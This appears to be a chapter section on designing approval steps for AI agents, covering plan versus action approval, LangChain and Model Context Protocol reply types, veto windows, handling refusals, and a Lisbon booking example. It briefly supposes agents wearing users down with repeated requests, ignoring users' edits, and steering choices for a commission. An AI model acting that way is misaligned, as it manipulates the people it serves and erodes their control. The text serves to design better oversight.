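Besides the timing of an approval step, designers can change what it shows the user, which replies it accepts and what the agent does when nobody answers. Existing products differ in all three. Each change addresses some of the objections to a bare yes or no, but most take more of the user's time.

### Actions, plans and finished results

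When a user approves single actions, each decision comes just before the action, so the user can still stop a deletion. But users can't tell much from one command about where the task is heading, and a long task produces many prompts. Plan approval replaces most of these prompts with one larger decision. It also gives users some influence before the agent has ruled anything out, which partly counters the view that whoever proposes largely decides.

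*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built around this idea. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes in a message or have the agent draft a new plan. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger can correct that step before the search starts.

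Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions that required web browsing and work with files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18%, so some of the gain came from the user doing the work. Unlike the simulated user, real users can step in whenever they like, but they rarely have a written solution.

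The results of He and colleagues' experiment are less favourable. The table shows how often the agent produced a correct result in four of the six tasks, depending on what users could do.

| Task | No involvement | Check actions | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
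| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent had combined two transactions into one step, so it carried out only one of them. Users who could edit the plan sometimes separated the two, but most didn't. In the alarm task, editing damaged a plan that was already correct. The differences in the flight task and in the overall average were small enough to be due to chance.

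The main limit of plan approval is that a correct plan can still lead to a wrong result. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users could catch this only by checking the agent's actions, because the plan didn't specify which itinerary the agent would choose. Across the whole experiment, even the best plans led to a correct result only two-thirds of the time.

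Users also found flawed plans convincing. In each of the three tasks with a flawed plan, between 79% and 97% of users who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar behaviour among experienced developers, who treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduces a successor to Magentic-UI that plans step by step instead of making a complete plan first, which makes it easier to change course during a long task. It still asks for explicit approval at critical points, but it has less to show the user at the start. Microsoft still offers the older version with its plan editor.

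The third option is to let the agent finish a unit of work and then have the user accept or undo all of its changes together. The user then judges the actual result instead of a prediction of it, but an early mistake can waste all of the work.

This works only if the user can reverse the result. Huang and Zhou compare an agent's plan to a "saga", a method from database engineering that pairs each step with another that undoes it. An agent can cancel a refundable hotel booking, but it can't take back a passport number it has given to a travel site.

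Users may also accept faults in finished work. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. One participant noticed that the agent had returned five of six tuna recipes and decided that five were enough. Another saw the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site and trusted it anyway. The first decision may have been sensible, since a sixth recipe was hardly worth the trouble, but the second could have produced a wrong answer that looked complete.

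### Which actions reach the user

The main answer to approval fatigue is to sort actions by how reversible and how serious they are. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action in advance. The agent must ask before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but not before scrolling a page, which never is. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, because one button opens a menu and another places an order. In these cases, a language model looks at the specific action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

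A fixed rule can do the same job more predictably. The *Human-in-the-loop* documentation for LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, shows a rule that lets an agent write files inside its own workspace but requires the user's approval to write them anywhere else. Another lets the agent read from a database but requires approval for any command that might change it. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they sort commands by their form, so the second would let the agent read a table of customers' medical records without approval.

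The participants in Magentic-UI's study disagreed about which actions should need their approval. Half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, since they could easily remove it. Two would have liked to be asked about more than the critical decisions. The participants who mentioned payments, sending emails or signing up for subscriptions wanted to approve them. Microsoft Research reports that, after similar experience, it adjusted its newer browsing model so that safety checks no longer interfered with useful work such as filling in forms.

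Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up. An agent that may spend £30 without asking can spend £700 in 24 purchases. Huang and Zhou recommend supplementing the approval step with limits that apply whatever the user says, such as a spending cap or a restricted network connection. These limits work even when no one is paying attention, but they also block some legitimate work.

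A sorting rule can even cancel a refusal. LangChain's software applies the rule before asking the user and again after the user answers. If the rule no longer requires review the second time, the action runs even if the user has just rejected it. Suppose a rule requires approval for database changes only outside office hours, and the office opens at 9:00. If the agent asks at 8:55 and the user says no at 9:05, the change goes ahead. LangChain therefore tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same action.

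### How the user replies

LangChain's toolkit lets the user approve an action, edit it, reject it with or without a reason, or answer a question the agent has asked. The developer chooses which of these replies to allow for each tool. In one of LangChain's examples, the user can edit a file before the agent saves it but can only approve or reject a database command.

Letting the user edit a proposal addresses the complaint that a yes or no tells the agent too little. It also weakens the agent's power as proposer, because the user can change the outcome instead of only blocking it. Four of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a third option when its approval prompts offered only yes and no.

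But the agent has to adapt to the change. LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to reconsider its approach and perhaps carry out the action twice. Its newer mode adds a note telling the model that a person replaced the action on purpose and that it shouldn't repeat the original. Three participants using Magentic-UI also found that the agent hadn't taken up their changes to the plan, and one complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

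Written feedback takes less knowledge than an edit, since the user can say what is wrong without working out how to fix it. The people in He and colleagues' study could do either while the agent worked. They specified an action 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times, even though specifying one meant picking it from a list and filling in the details. They may have found specifying an action quicker than explaining the problem and checking whether the agent had understood.

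Software may handle two similar replies very differently, so developers need to choose between them carefully. LangChain's toolkit counts a user's answer to a question as a successful result. If a developer uses that type of reply to refuse a deletion, the model will treat the deletion as successful.

Menus are another option. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services such as a hotel's booking system, includes them in *Elicitation* (2026). "Elicitation" means a service's request for more information in the middle of a task. The service can send a short form with fields for text, numbers and dates, and lists from which the user picks one or several options. The user must be able to review and change the answers before sending them.

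A menu spares users from having to put their preferences into words, but the agent or service still chooses what goes on the list.

The form can also arrive with answers already filled in. Under the standard, applications that support such defaults should show them, so a user who presses "submit" without reading sends back whatever the service suggested. A hotel that filled in its most expensive room would be proposing that room, even though the form looks like a question. A designer can avoid this by leaving a field blank when the service would benefit from a particular answer.

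The standard keeps forms short by ruling out complicated nested questions. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide for Python programmers, a form interrupts a person in the middle of a task, and anything more elaborate belongs in the original request. But five of Magentic-UI's 12 participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, such as what their restaurant budget was. Two of those five preferred to get all the questions at once.

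### What silence means

A user who doesn't answer may be asleep, busy or undecided. If the protocol requires explicit consent, the agent does nothing until the user approves. LangChain's toolkit works this way, and an unanswered request stays open. With a veto window, as at level six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the user objects in time, so the proposal becomes the default.

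Zhu and colleagues recommend veto windows to combine the advantages of delegation with some control, but their experiment didn't include one. To see when veto windows make sense, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which the user wants 90 and doesn't want the other 10. The user answers half of the requests in time, always correctly.

| | Wanted actions carried out | Unwanted actions carried out |
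|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | 45 | 0 |
| Veto window | 90 | 5 |

The veto window results in 45 more wanted actions and 5 more unwanted ones. If each wanted action is worth 1 unit, the window is better as long as each unwanted action does less than 9 units of damage.

This limit stays the same even if the user answers more often. With 90% of requests answered, the window adds 9 wanted actions and 1 unwanted one, which is still nine to one. The two designs differ only when the user is silent: the agent does nothing under explicit consent and acts without supervision under a veto window. A designer should therefore use a veto window only for actions that the agent could reasonably take alone. The choice matters less when the user is more attentive, but a veto window is still unsuitable for deleting a database.

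The software itself should also display the deadline, which would give users some protection against invented deadlines like the two-minute limit in Pan and colleagues' simulated negotiations.

The Model Context Protocol treats silence as a separate reply. A user can "accept" a request, "decline" it or "cancel" it. Declining means choosing "no", while cancelling covers closing the window, pressing Escape, clicking elsewhere or a page failing to load. The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them through, has the same three replies.

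This distinction requires no extra effort from the user, because it only records what they did anyway. If yes and no were the only replies, the software would have to record a closed window as one of them. A travel agent that counted it as a no could learn to avoid afternoon flights because its user once closed the window to answer the phone, while one that counted it as a yes could book a trip the user hadn't approved. Recording closed windows separately still doesn't show why each one was closed, and some people close the window because they dislike the offer.

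### What follows a no

The distinction also helps the agent decide what to do next. The Model Context Protocol suggests offering alternatives after a decline and asking again later after a cancellation. LangChain is stricter by default. If the user rejects an action without giving a reason, it instructs the model not to try the same action again unless the user asks. This discourages an agent from repeating a request until a tired user gives in. However, the model may not follow the instruction, which also doesn't cover a slightly different action with the same effect.

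For actions with lasting consequences, LangChain advises developers to specify in the rejection whether the agent should give up, ask a question or look for a safer method. In one of its examples, the agent proposes deleting old orders from a database, and the user rejects this with a message to archive them first.

Many users won't bother to write a reason for refusing. An agent could instead follow a refusal with a short menu, such as "wrong time", "too expensive" and "no longer travelling", plus a space for anything else. The user could answer with one tap, and the agent would use the answer to decide whether to change the proposal or stop. Limiting the agent to one or two further proposals would prevent it from wearing the user down, but would also end some searches just before the agent found a good option.

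A designer must also decide whether a corrected proposal needs to be approved again. Three participants in Magentic-UI's study found it excessive to request a change and then approve the plan containing it. Skipping the second approval would save time, but the agent might have misunderstood the request, as happened to some participants. One compromise is to show the new version with the changes marked, and to ask again only if the agent has altered something the user didn't mention.

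### Two designs for the Lisbon trip

In the original Lisbon example, the agent proposed one package for £640 and accepted only yes or no. The user never learned about the afternoon flight or that the fare was non-refundable. Two designs that combine the choices above would avoid this.

In the first design, the agent searches freely and, before booking anything, asks the user to choose from three packages that differ in ways the user hasn't mentioned: the dawn flight with the nearby hotel for £640, the direct afternoon flight with the tram ride for £655, and a refundable version of the afternoon trip for £680. In the second design, the user sets the rules at the start, and the agent buys a refundable package that fits them and asks the user afterwards.

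| | Ask first | Book first |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One of three packages | A finished booking |
| What the agent may do alone | Search and compare | Buy a refundable package for up to £700 |
| Replies | Pick a package, edit one or explain what is wrong | Keep, change or cancel the booking |
| If the user doesn't answer | The agent reminds them once and books nothing | The booking becomes final at 9 p.m. the next day |
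| After a no | One question, then one new menu | A refund and one question, then one new booking |

Neither design asks the user to approve a plan, since a plan written before the search would say nothing about the dawn departure.

Payment differs too. Under the Model Context Protocol, a service can't collect card details through an ordinary form and must send the user to a web page instead. Accepting shows only that the user agreed to open the page, so an agent that asks first should confirm that the payment went through before reporting the trip as booked. The agent that books first needs advance permission to pay, so the £700 cap has to be built into the payment system, not just given to the agent as an instruction.

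Booking first is more convenient for a user who spends the day in meetings with their phone off, because they come back to a confirmed trip. The other agent would have bought nothing, and the fares may have risen. But if the user no longer wants to go and misses the message, they lose £680. Suppose a confirmed booking saves a user who does want the trip £60 in time and higher fares. By the same reasoning as for veto windows, booking first is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 92% sure that the user wants the trip, since 680/(680 + 60) ≈ 0.92. If the airline would still refund all but £100 after the deadline, the agent would need to be only about 63% sure.

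The designs also differ in how well they protect the user's preferences. The menu shows that paying £15 more would avoid the dawn start, which the user might never have thought to mention. The agent that books first shows only one package, and the user will probably keep it if it seems acceptable. That agent therefore has more proposer power, and a commission on certain hotels would make this worse. An agent with a commission could also put three expensive hotels on a menu, but the user would at least have a chance to notice the pattern.

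For this user and this trip, asking first is the better design, because the agent has no information yet about what they would give up to avoid an early flight. Someone who flies to Lisbon every month could start the same way and switch to the other design after a few trips. Magentic-UI supports a simpler version of this by letting users save a plan that worked and rerun it for routine tasks, such as booking a shuttle to work. The monthly traveller would still need the refund period, because a saved plan won't show that next month's meeting has moved.
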